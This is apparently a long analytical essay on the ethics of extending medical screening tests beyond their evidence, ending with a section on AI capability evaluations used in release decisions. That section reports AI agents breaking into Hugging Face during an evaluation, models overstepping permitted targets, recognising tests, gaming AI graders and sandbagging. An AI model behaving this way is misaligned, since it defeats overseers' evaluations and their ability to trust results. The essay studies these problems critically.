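This is a strong objection to hiding a result that a doctor already has, but a weaker reason for running a test, because other people have to perform the test, explain it and often pay for it. The result also has to be informative. If only 4% of positive results for a rare deletion are correct, a pregnant woman who gets one learns little except that she needs another test.

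Plutynski (2012), in *Ethical Issues in Cancer Screening and Prevention*, writes that unnecessary tests "should not be touted as a human right". She was responding to anger in 2009, when the US Preventive Services Task Force advised women in their forties to decide with their doctors whether to have mammograms. Some critics said the panel was condemning women to an early death. In one model she cites, the risk of dying of breast cancer is 14 per 1,000 without screening and 9.1 per 1,000 with regular mammograms over 20 years. Leaflets that gave numbers generally described such a benefit as a reduction of about a third rather than half a percentage point, and two ethicists she quotes defended this as a way to encourage attendance. If women have a right to know, they should be given both figures.

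Some people would also rather not know. Most adults at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to take the predictive test, and parents who have a newborn tested for an adult-onset disease take that choice away from the child. Hofmann (2023), in *Biases in bioethics*, describes an "imperative of knowledge", the tendency to assume that knowing is always better than not knowing, and thinks it often underlies claims of a right to know. The case for this right is strongest when a well-informed adult asks for an accurate test, but even then the right does not oblige a health service to offer that test to everyone.

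### Consistency, and information that exists anyway

Fairness requires doctors to treat like cases alike. If a programme tests for one disease, families affected by another that is equally serious, treatable and easy to detect can reasonably ask why they are excluded.

The comparison has to cover everything that matters, including how common the condition is and what happens after a positive result. It also supports wider use only if the accepted use is justified. Kwee and colleagues point out that no professional medical organisation endorses whole-body scans for healthy people, although radiologists do much the same when they search every visible organ on an ordinary scan. They conclude that radiologists should search less, but offering whole-body scans would be equally consistent, so consistency alone cannot show which practice to change.

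Supporters of opportunistic screening usually add that the patient has already had the scan or given the blood, so a further search costs almost nothing. They also argue that a doctor who left a curable tumour undiscovered in a stored image would find that hard to explain to the family.

But a person or a program has to search a stored scan before it reveals anything, and searching produces false alarms as well as finding tumours. Kwee and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which an average of 23.6% of scans showed something unrelated to the reason for the scan. They compare this with a tube of blood. A laboratory could run hundreds of tests on it, but no doctor orders them all, because some would come back abnormal by chance. Once a radiologist has seen a suspicious lump, there is a strong duty to act on it. But running an extra program over the scan is a new test, so its supporters need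 evidence that patients do better when doctors act on its findings.

Dondorp and de Wert reject a variant of this argument, in which an American technology think tank claims that it hardly matters whether patients with an untreatable cancer learn of it early, since they will find out eventually. The think tank overlooks the months in which these patients would otherwise have felt well.

### Fairness to those left out

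Wealthy people can buy tests that a public programme does not offer, and researchers have often left women, older people and ethnic minorities out of trials. One argument for wider use is that if a test saves lives, it is unjust that only some people can get it. Campaigners in the United States made this argument for covering multi-cancer blood tests under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. *President Trump Signs Arrington’s Groundbreaking Cancer Detection Bill Into Law*, from the office of Rep. Jodey Arrington, says that the law will help ensure seniors "are not left behind".

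The president signed the law on 3 February 2026. By 20 February, the largest trial of such a test had missed its main goal, according to Patient Care Online's *NHS-Galleri Data Show Fewer Stage IV Cancers, but Primary Endpoint Missed* (2026). Medicare will not pay for the tests immediately, so the timing does not make the law wrong. But lacking access to a test is a disadvantage only if the test does more good than harm. In South Korea, richer people had more thyroid scans and more surgical complications, and equal access would have given poorer people more complications too.

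Fairness is a better argument for including neglected groups in research than for screening them without evidence. Black men have good reason to complain that too few of them took part in prostate trials. The TRANSFORM trial's recruitment target addresses that complaint, but screening Black men now would address it only if screening turned out to help them.

### Stronger proof from whoever offers the test

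Two British epidemiologists, Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland, published the best-known argument for restraint in 1971. They wrote that when a patient asks for help, the doctor does the best he can and is not responsible for gaps in medical knowledge, but a doctor who initiates screening should have "conclusive evidence" that it changes the course of the disease for a good share of the people tested.

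Ewart (2000), an American family doctor, compares ordinary care with a civil court and screening with a criminal court in *Primum Non Nocere and the Quality of Evidence*. The balance of probabilities is enough for ordinary care, but screening requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. One reason for the stricter standard is that the person who starts something is more responsible for its consequences. Another is that most of the harm of screening falls on healthy people, who have more to lose and gain less from a negative result. Such a result is a great relief to a woman with a breast lump, but only confirms what a woman without one already assumed.

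Ewart therefore wants harms and benefits counted separately, with extra weight on harms. Suppose a programme spares five people a serious disability but causes a serious disability in four people who were healthy. A simple count gives a net benefit of one person. If each harm to a healthy person counts one and a half times as much, the harms total six against five benefits, and the programme should not go ahead. Ewart does not propose a figure for the weight, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove one correct, so people who agree on every fact may still disagree about a close case.

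The distinction between offering a test and being asked for one is also not always clear, since many people ask for a test because a company or a doctor has told them it is valuable. *What Price Screening?*, an early article about proposals for mass screening in Bristol, quotes a good argument that the obligation to have evidence remains when the patient asks. The request rests on a belief that the test works, and doctors have a duty to say so if it does not. The same reasoning applies to commercial packages in Singapore, which commonly include tests that experts do not recommend, according to *Screening is not always healthy* (Yong, Wong and Voo, 2022). Giving screening another name should not lower the standard either. *Ethico-Political Aspects of Conceptualizing Screening* criticises a British dementia scheme that was called "case-finding", although it targeted a whole group instead of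 patients whom doctors had picked out individually.

Taken literally, "conclusive evidence" is too strict a requirement for a disease with a few cases a year. Ewart accepts this, and approves of cervical screening even without a randomised trial because the population data are good enough. In 2000 he called the American Cancer Society's recommendation of PSA screening unethical. The European trial later found that PSA screening prevents some deaths, but the society did not know that when it made the recommendation.

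### How medicine's duty expanded

Cochrane and Holland's rule tells doctors what to prove before they screen. Hofmann (2022), in *Managing the moral expansion of medicine*, asks why doctors came to feel obliged to look for disease in healthy people at all. For most of its history, he argues, medicine's duty was to relieve pain and suffering. That duty has since expanded in three ways:

- From suffering that people feel to things they cannot feel, such as a high PSA level or raised blood pressure.
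- From present suffering to suffering that may come later.
- From relieving suffering to promoting happiness and other positive wellbeing, as when clinics offer to enhance appearance or intelligence.

Most of the wider uses of tests belong to the first two. A newborn with low enzyme activity for Krabbe disease feels nothing and may never fall ill, yet people who see the result feel that somebody must act. Hofmann thinks the problem arises because doctors have become better at detecting abnormalities than at predicting what they will lead to. The causes he lists include patients' demands, professional prestige, industry revenue, fear of lawsuits and the belief that early is better than late. Sometimes the motive is access to care. Some organisations for people with obesity say that it is not a disease but want it classified as one so that health services will treat it.

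Hofmann doubts that any traditional definition of medicine can set the limit. Defining medicine as the treatment of disease doesn't work, because the definition of disease keeps expanding and because vaccines are widely accepted even though they don't treat disease. Medicine's goals don't set a limit either, since one of them is preventing early death, and supporters of cancer screening say they are doing that.

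He suggests a gradient of priority instead. Relieving or preventing suffering ranks above promoting happiness, because people agree more about what is bad than about what is good. Present suffering generally ranks above future suffering, because doctors know more about it. Since this second ranking depends on uncertainty rather than time, a future harm that is almost certain still ranks high. PKU screening therefore ranks high, while a score that lowers an embryo's risk of schizophrenia from 1% to 0.5% ranks low. The gradient helps set priorities, but it does not set a limit on how much uncertainty is acceptable.

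### Two slippery slopes

Opponents of a new use often warn that it will lead to worse ones, which can mean two things. The logical version is that the reasons for accepting one step also justify the next, so there is no principled place to stop. If doctors may test embryos for Huntington's disease, they may test for the milder mutation, then for BRCA variants, then for small statistical risks. This reverses the argument from consistency, in which supporters accept the first step and conclude that the next is acceptable too. Opponents reject the last step and conclude that the first was a mistake.

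The argument for extending a test step by step from one group to the next fails if the groups differ in a relevant way. One such difference is the probability of disease, which falls from near certainty in the first group to a fraction of one per cent in the last. Nobody can name the exact percentage at which testing stops being worthwhile, but the first and last groups still differ. Countries set a voting age even though the exact age is similarly arbitrary.

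The empirical version is a prediction that one step will make the next more likely, whether or not the reasons carry over. It needs evidence of a mechanism, and several exist in medicine. KevinMD's *What is guideline creep in medicine* (2025), a doctor's opinion piece, describes how an optional treatment becomes recommended, then standard, until a doctor who withholds it seems negligent. Ewart saw the same process in screening, where doctors follow weak recommendations for fear of criticism and so turn them into the standard of care. Fetal monitoring became standard in this way. Early adoption can also make it harder to run a trial whose results might have stopped the next step, as happened with cooling after cardiac arrest and PSA testing.

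Medical tests do not inevitably spread beyond their original purpose. Koreans cut back on thyroid scans, and the Dutch prenatal programme left out the sex chromosomes although the laboratories could have analysed them. Famous cases of expansion also exaggerate the risk, since few people write about tests that are still used only as intended.

### The victims of restraint

Caution can also do severe harm. The United States added spinal muscular atrophy to its federal newborn screening list in 2018, the same year the British committee advised against screening for it. England did not announce screening until 2026. Treatment works far better before symptoms appear, so some children born there in those eight years probably have disabilities that a heel-prick test and early treatment could have prevented. In *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis*, Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues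 (2025) grant that wider criteria for disease can reduce underdiagnosis and get appropriate care to more people, though such criteria often risk overdiagnosis.

Critics can also question the extra weight Ewart gives to harm. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act, and *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (Caviola, Mannino and colleagues, 2014) lists it among the biases likely to distort moral judgement of new technology. A parent whose child was never screened may not care whether the state acted or failed to act. Still, the responsibility that comes with offering a test is more than a bias, and some extra weight on harm seems justified.

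How long to wait depends largely on how good the existing evidence is. Suppose a programme will either save 100 lives a year or cause 100 deaths a year through needless operations. A country can adopt it at once and never check, or wait five years for a trial that gives the right answer and adopt it only if it works. The table shows the expected number of lives saved over 20 years.

| Chance that the programme works | Adopt at once | Wait for the trial |
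|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 900 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 95% | 1,800 | 1,425 |

At 60%, waiting is clearly better, although 500 people will die needlessly during the wait if the programme works. At 95%, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents. The numbers are invented and real programmes are rarely so symmetrical, but requiring the same proof for every programme would be wrong for some of them. A third option is to offer the programme to a randomly chosen half of the population during the five years, which gives some people early access and still produces a trial.

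### Bias in both directions

Supporters of new technology often accuse their opponents of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Bostrom and Ord, two philosophers writing about human enhancement, proposed the reversal test to check for it. Under this test, a doctor who opposes lowering the PSA cut-off from 4.0 to 3.0 should also ask whether to raise it to 5.0. A doctor who opposes both changes needs a reason to think that 4.0 is about right, and a range taken from 472 men is a weak reason. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, replies that an instinctive attachment to the status quo may have some lasting adaptive value. That is a reason to examine the instinct before dismissing it, but it hardly applies to a cut-off only a few decades old.

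Hofmann (2019), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, argues that unwarranted optimism about science and technology may be just as strong as the opposite bias, which favors the status quo. *Round hole, square peg*, a study of Norwegian health policy documents, found this optimism throughout. The documents presented new technology as necessary and hinted at the consequences of not adopting it.

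In testing, the two biases often act in turn, with enthusiasm for progress helping to bring a test into use and attachment to existing practice then keeping it there. *Health technology assessments conducted in health care facilities* examined 87 reports by four hospital evaluation units and found that they tended to recommend technologies their own hospital already used. This tendency appeared to be independent of how effective the evaluators judged a technology to be, so it may not just reflect hospitals having adopted the better ones. An evaluation is therefore more likely to be impartial if it takes place before the hospital buys the technology.

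### Proposed limits and how they have worked

Riggs and Ubel would start with professional societies, whose guidelines strongly influence what doctors do. At a minimum, they say, a society should not recommend a new test or treatment until someone has shown that it benefits the patients in question. A society could go further by advising against an unproven use, or by coordinating efforts to collect data on it.

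This would cost little, but societies may be reluctant. *Guidelines on Chemotherapy in Advanced Stage Gynecological Malignancies* notes that advice against a treatment can reduce the income of a society's members. Outsiders may also find it hard to see why a society approved a guideline. *Approval processes in evidence-based clinical practice guidelines sponsored by medical specialty societies* (Sonis and Chen, 2020) found that 27 of 36 American societies required approval by a committee representing the whole society, and that none specified the criteria. Advice may also come too late. Routine chromosome screening of embryos had been common for years when the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in 2024 that nobody had shown its value. Hofmann lists several campaigns against overuse since 2006, including Choosing Wisely, but says the harms have persisted.

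Insurers have more leverage, because they can refuse to pay for a new use unless patients join a study. Medicare did this from 2013 with brain scans for amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. In the main study, IDEAS, doctors changed their plans for about 60% of patients after seeing the scan, but hospital admissions over the next year did not fall by the 10% the researchers had hoped for. Medicare dropped the study requirement in 2023, after new Alzheimer's drugs had given doctors another reason to order the scan. The scheme's evidence was weaker than it could have been because it had no randomised comparison. Finland used a better design from 2004, when it introduced a bowel cancer test by inviting a random half of the target age group. Early results showed no reduction in deaths, although the follow-up was short.

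The new Medicare law on multi-cancer tests ties payment to evidence more loosely. According to MedChi (2026), Maryland's medical society, a test must have FDA approval and show clinical benefit to be covered. Legisletter's *S. 339* (2026) adds that payment could begin in 2028, but people already 68 by the start of that year would not be covered unless the test later earns a top federal rating. The law was promoted as a benefit for seniors, but it will therefore exclude most of them at first. How well the law limits unproven use will depend on whether officials accept a fall in stage IV diagnoses as a clinical benefit or wait for data on deaths.

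Regulators can also name excluded uses and set an expiry date on an approval, as the MHRA did with the Innova test. Critics could cite the exclusion when schools began testing contacts daily, and the expiry date forced a review within six months. But the government found another legal basis for the school scheme, and by the time of the review, the government's testing programme depended on the kit. An expiry date is a stronger limit if the regulator has already approved an alternative.

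Standing committees can compare a proposed use with others and review it again when the evidence changes, which a single authorisation cannot do. The British committee has turned down popular proposals, including general prostate screening, and publishes its reasons. Such a committee still needs politicians to leave it in place and accept unwelcome advice. The health department disbanded the American committee on newborn screening in 2025. After the mammography dispute of 2009, Congress wrote into the 2010 health care law that insurers should disregard the Task Force's new breast screening advice. In 2024 the Task Force recommended mammograms every two years from the age of 40, citing newer evidence, including rising rates of breast cancer among women in their forties.

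## AI model evaluations used to decide on release

In medicine, regulators and standing committees can refuse a new use of a test. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, and they now rely partly on tests that researchers built to compare models or warn of danger. A developer that treats a good result as a reason to release a model is using the test for a new purpose, and the evidence that it works for its original purpose may not apply.

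### Tests for comparison and tests for warning

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that lets researchers compare models. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Researchers built the evaluations of dangerous abilities to give developers and governments early warning.

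A benchmark can rank models correctly without showing that the best of them is good enough for a particular job. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, medicine, software and law in which systems with high benchmark scores were not reliably useful. Some high-scoring code-writing systems introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions. The cases are examples rather than a random sample, so they do not show how common the problem is.

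The same paper describes a hypothetical organisation deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports a benchmark score of 89% and says engineers finish tasks 32% faster. The organisation would go ahead based on those figures, but neither shows whether junior engineers will still learn to program or whether the security team will have more flaws to fix.

### How results enter release decisions

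OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI is supposed to release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI organises its model reports around these judgements. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the report for two models released in November 2026, goes through the assessments of biological, cyber and self-improvement threats and then the safeguards.

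Anthropic made a similar decision when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests had ruled out that earlier models could substantially help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. The company added stricter protections without having established that the model was dangerous. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, and it also shows that Anthropic had relied on clean test results to justify lighter protections for earlier models.

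Developers also use evaluations to reassure customers. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, begins with benchmark scores and then describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

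Three proposals in the US Congress would give evaluations legal force, though none had become law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

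A regulator needs a result that shows danger to block a model, but if it must approve models before release, it needs a reason to approve them, and the easiest reason to obtain is a set of evaluations that found no sign of danger.

### From alarm to all-clear

Developers use an evaluation to rule in danger when they hold back a model because it succeeded at a dangerous task, and to rule out danger when they release a model because it failed. As with Covid rapid tests, rule-out use is riskier, because a clean result can lead developers to drop a delay or safeguards they would otherwise have kept.

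A model's success on a test is also stronger evidence than its failure. Breaking into a test network once shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability, because the failure could be due to chance, poor instructions, too few tools or a lack of effort.

### What 50 failed attempts can show

Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a dangerous task 50 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup>, or about 5.8%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 6%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

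| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

The true rate may still be zero. But a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would pass the 50-attempt test about 60% of the time, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

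The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that real users will work under the same conditions as the testers. If a misleading instruction makes the model go wrong the same way each time, 50 attempts reveal little more than one. The 6% limit also applies only to the task, instructions and tools that the testers used, so it may not hold for a user who has better tools or asks for something slightly different.

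The same arithmetic applies to the result for GPT-6 Astra. A rate of 0% is much more reassuring after 3,000 attempts than after 50. But the improvement over the earlier model would be convincing even in a small test, because a model that overstepped 48% of the time would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of completing ten attempts without overstepping.

### Abilities that a weak setup hides

Small changes in conditions can change what an AI evaluation measures, just as one medical assay can serve as several different tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can discover security flaws in software. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may solve the task from memory. If the model can search the internet, it may find someone else's description of the flaw. Cutting off internet access prevents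 that search but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

A model plays the games in ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, the software that passes it information and determines what it can remember. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The score tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries.

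ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the memory features that the model's maker designed for it. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The GPT-6.2 Astra figures are also ARC Prize's, as quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first row is OpenAI's own comparison on the public games.

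| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Which column to use depends on the question. The standard setup suits the benchmark's original purpose, because every company's model plays under the same conditions. The adapted setup better shows what a customer can get from the model. To rule out a dangerous ability, testers would need at least the adapted setup, and preferably a stronger one, because a determined user will go beyond the minimal interface. If the games had been a test for a dangerous skill, the standard setup would have suggested that GPT-6 Astra failed at more than a third of it, when the model had almost completely mastered it.

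The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring the era of artificial general intelligence based on a 99.9% score. The headline goes too far, since the harness only let the model remember its own reasoning, much as a human player would. But the criticism of the claim about general intelligence is fair. ARC Prize regards the result as a major milestone but does not call the model generally intelligent, because the games are closed, predictable worlds with definite goals.

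An evaluation that finds no dangerous capabilities can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any further training. People who use a released model for months may find similar improvements that the testers did not think of. A developer could allow for this by repeating its evaluations whenever somebody publishes a better harness, and by acting before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous.

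### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently because it recognises a test is harder to correct for than a weak harness that testers know about. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC (the measure used for the Epic sepsis model) of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are now more than a year old. Recognising a test when asked also doesn't show that a model would behave differently because of it, though the model would have to recognise the test to do so.

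GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test is hard to interpret. The test used hacking problems that a model solves by finding a flag, which is a piece of hidden text. In some of the hardest problems, OpenAI put a second flag as bait in the surrounding test software, outside the permitted target. A model that leaves the second flag alone may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognized the flag as bait. Testers can look for signs of this recognition in the model's written reasoning, but they will find them only if the model writes them down.

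OpenAI built the test after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Mowshowitz makes a milder complaint, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. He also warns of sandbagging, or performing below one's real ability.

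Further training can partly counter sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training the models again on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. Testers could do the same with any model that performs suspiciously badly, but they would need someone who can demonstrate the dangerous task. An ability that researchers hid on purpose may also be easier to recover than one that a model hides without being trained to.

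### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks often report the share of tasks a model solves in one try, or in at least one of several tries. A hospital that wants to rely on a model needs to know how likely the model is to succeed on every try. A model with a 60% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in four tries 97% of the time, but in all four only 13% of the time.

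*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text.

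A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time, which explains part of the drop. The questions are also harder for AI than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. This spectrum effect is deliberate and suits the exam's aim of finding weaknesses, but it means that 85.8% is not a measure of how reliable these models are in ordinary work.

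Evaluating a model for danger therefore requires a different measure from evaluating it for medical use. An attacker can discard 99 failures and use the one success, so an evaluation for danger should count the best a model achieves over many tries. Medical evaluations should instead count how often the model fails, since a patient gets one answer. A developer that quotes the same average score for both will tend to understate the danger and overstate the reliability.

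### Diagnosing simulated patients

Evaluation of medical AI has moved well beyond exam questions, as in the testing of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates AI models to diagnose disease. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an early version was tested. The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and gave a doctor or an AI only a short summary of each. The doctor or AI then had to ask questions and order tests, and a separate AI model revealed each finding only on request. If they ordered a test that the original patient never had, that model made up a plausible result.

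In October 2026 Microsoft published a newer study in Science. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) gives the results:

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The differences are large, and the study addresses two earlier objections. The doctors in the 2025 version averaged only 20% on the journal cases, but they were not allowed to look anything up, so a weak setup can understate human ability as well as a model's. The emergency cases also matter because journals choose unusual cases, and a system that excels at those might look for rare diseases in patients who have common ones. The early version did not simply order every test, since its tests cost about 20% less than the doctors'.

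The study is strong evidence that the system can reason through a written case better than a generalist working alone, but a hospital deciding whether to use it would need to know more. The simulated patient answers every question accurately, while real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, and people using chatbots in the Oxford study did far worse than the chatbots alone. A generalist with a baffling patient would also normally call a specialist rather than work alone. Medical software can also lose accuracy in a new place. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC was only 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 other deliveries, and recovered to 0.75 after they refitted it to local data.

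The next step would be a trial in which doctors see real patients with and without the system, and researchers count missed diagnoses, unnecessary procedures and deaths. Until then, MAI-DxO's 83% figure measures only performance in a simulation, and a clinic that used the system unsupervised because of that figure would be using it beyond what it was tested for.

### AI judges in clinical work

Paying doctors to grade many thousands of AI answers is too expensive, so researchers often use another AI model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this for tasks such as clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning and medical questions. Where studies compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially by task. A judge may favour the first answer it is given, a longer answer, a fluent answer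 with weak reasoning, or an answer from a related model. Researchers can reduce some of these biases by shuffling the answers, hiding which model wrote them and combining several judges.

An automated judge used in research can make many mistakes and still rank two systems correctly, as long as its mistakes affect both equally. Li and colleagues argue that medical AI needs continuous monitoring instead of a single evaluation, and that only automated judging can do this at the necessary scale. But such monitoring would bring automated judges into live clinical work, where each mistake concerns a particular patient.

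Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are dangerous, and a judge detects 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It stops 80 dangerous answers, lets 20 through and raises 495 false alarms, so about one flag in seven is correct. The judge agrees with the experts on 95% of the answers, but a judge that called every answer safe would agree with them on 99%.

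Many of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. The judge that calls everything safe has a kappa of 0, and the more useful one has a kappa of about 0.22. Kappa still does not show which mistakes matter. A judge that shares the assistant's misconceptions will miss the errors that the assistant is most likely to make.

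Such a judge does some good as an extra check on answers that would have reached patients anyway. It becomes risky if the hospital stops having doctors read the answers the judge passes, which would turn a rule-in use into a rule-out use without any change in the software. A study of the judge as a grader would not have tested the rule-out use.

### Naming the decision before building the test

Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations, propose that evaluators first establish who will use the result and what that person has to decide. The evaluators would then describe the threat, identify the abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous.

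In their example, an official deciding whether to allow a new model worries that it could help software developers without security training attack the power plants or other critical infrastructure where they work. These developers can already program and, as insiders, don't need to research the target from outside, but they lack a way to move from one computer in the network to another without detection. The evaluators therefore test whether the model can help with that, and they set the danger level at code that standard security software would probably fail to notice. A general hacking benchmark would have mixed this ability with many irrelevant ones.

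They also want everyone to agree on the threshold at the design stage, in terms that experts can apply without dispute. This would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Medical researchers similarly state a trial's main outcome in advance, so it was clear that NHS-Galleri had missed its target, regardless of what GRAIL emphasised.

Mondal and Bhardwaj apply similar reasoning to usefulness. They would first list the people a system affects and what each group is trying to achieve, then choose the measures. They define the benefit to each person as the change in what that person can do because of the system. This benefit can be negative, for example if a programmer's unaided skills decline.

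Bellibatlu and colleagues describe tests for medical software that can return pass, fail or inconclusive, depending on whether the confidence interval clears the threshold. In hospital records of people with diabetes, a model gave stable results when the same facts were recorded in different ways. But its AUROC differed by 0.26 between groups of patients, and moving the cut-off changed the verdict for up to 49% of patients. A single accuracy figure would not have revealed either failure. A dangerous-capability test in which all 50 attempts failed would also be inconclusive if the developer had decided beforehand that a success rate of 1% was too high.

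Starting from the decision has limits. Nobody can list every harmful use of a general-purpose model, so Gekker and colleagues suggest revising the list as work proceeds. They base their recommendations on experience and call for experiments to test them. The method is most useful for preventing a result from being used for other decisions. If a certificate states that a model cannot help an insider attack a power plant, and gives the date, tools and number of attempts, it would be difficult to present as proof that the model is safe.

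### Whether an imperfect test is better than none

Developers can reasonably defend using imperfect evaluations to decide on release. Waiting for perfect ones would stop releases altogether, and an untested model is no safer than one that passed a weak test. The results are also only one input. Experts interpret them, safeguards block dangerous requests, companies monitor use after release, and some models reach a few customers first, as GPT-6 Astra did.

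Excessive caution also does harm. Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict evaluation can deny people the benefits of a harmless model. A rural clinic, for example, has to go without a model that could help it diagnose patients until the model is approved. Gekker and colleagues also warn that after several false alarms, decision makers may ignore a real one.

The defence is right about evaluations used as alarms, but it is weaker when they are used to rule out danger, because the other protections may depend on the same result. Suppose an evaluation, a set of safeguards and a monitoring system each miss 30% of dangerous cases. If they work independently, fewer than 3% of cases get past all three. But if the developer applies the safeguards and monitoring only to models that the evaluation flags, at least 30% get through, because the cases it misses face no other protection. A developer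 can avoid this by keeping some protections in place for every advanced model, whatever the evaluations find.

The same company also often builds the model, designs the evaluation, interprets the result and profits from the release. The British health department had a similar conflict of roles with its Covid tests. An outside evaluator would help, provided it can choose the test conditions and publish results the company dislikes.

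### Where the medical comparison breaks down

A doctor can estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease despite a negative test because researchers have measured how common the disease is. No one has a similar figure for how common a dangerous ability is among AI models. Each new model differs from the last and is usually more capable, so past models are a poor guide to how likely the next one is to have the ability.

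The meaning of a clean result depends heavily on how likely the model was to have the dangerous ability before testing. Suppose an evaluation detects 70% of models that have the ability and clears 95% of those that do not. If experts initially put the chance at 10%, a clean result lowers it to about 3%. An initial estimate of 50% falls to 24%, and one of 80% falls only to 56%. As models improve, the initial probability rises, so the same clean result should reassure people less. The detection rate itself is usually unknown, because measuring it requires models that certainly have the ability, such as the password-locked ones.

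An AI model can also adapt to a test, whereas measuring a man's PSA does not change how much his prostate releases. The model may recognise the test, or its developer may train it on similar tasks, and either can raise its score more than it improves its behaviour. Evaluators therefore have to keep some tests secret and replace them often, which makes it harder to compare results over time.

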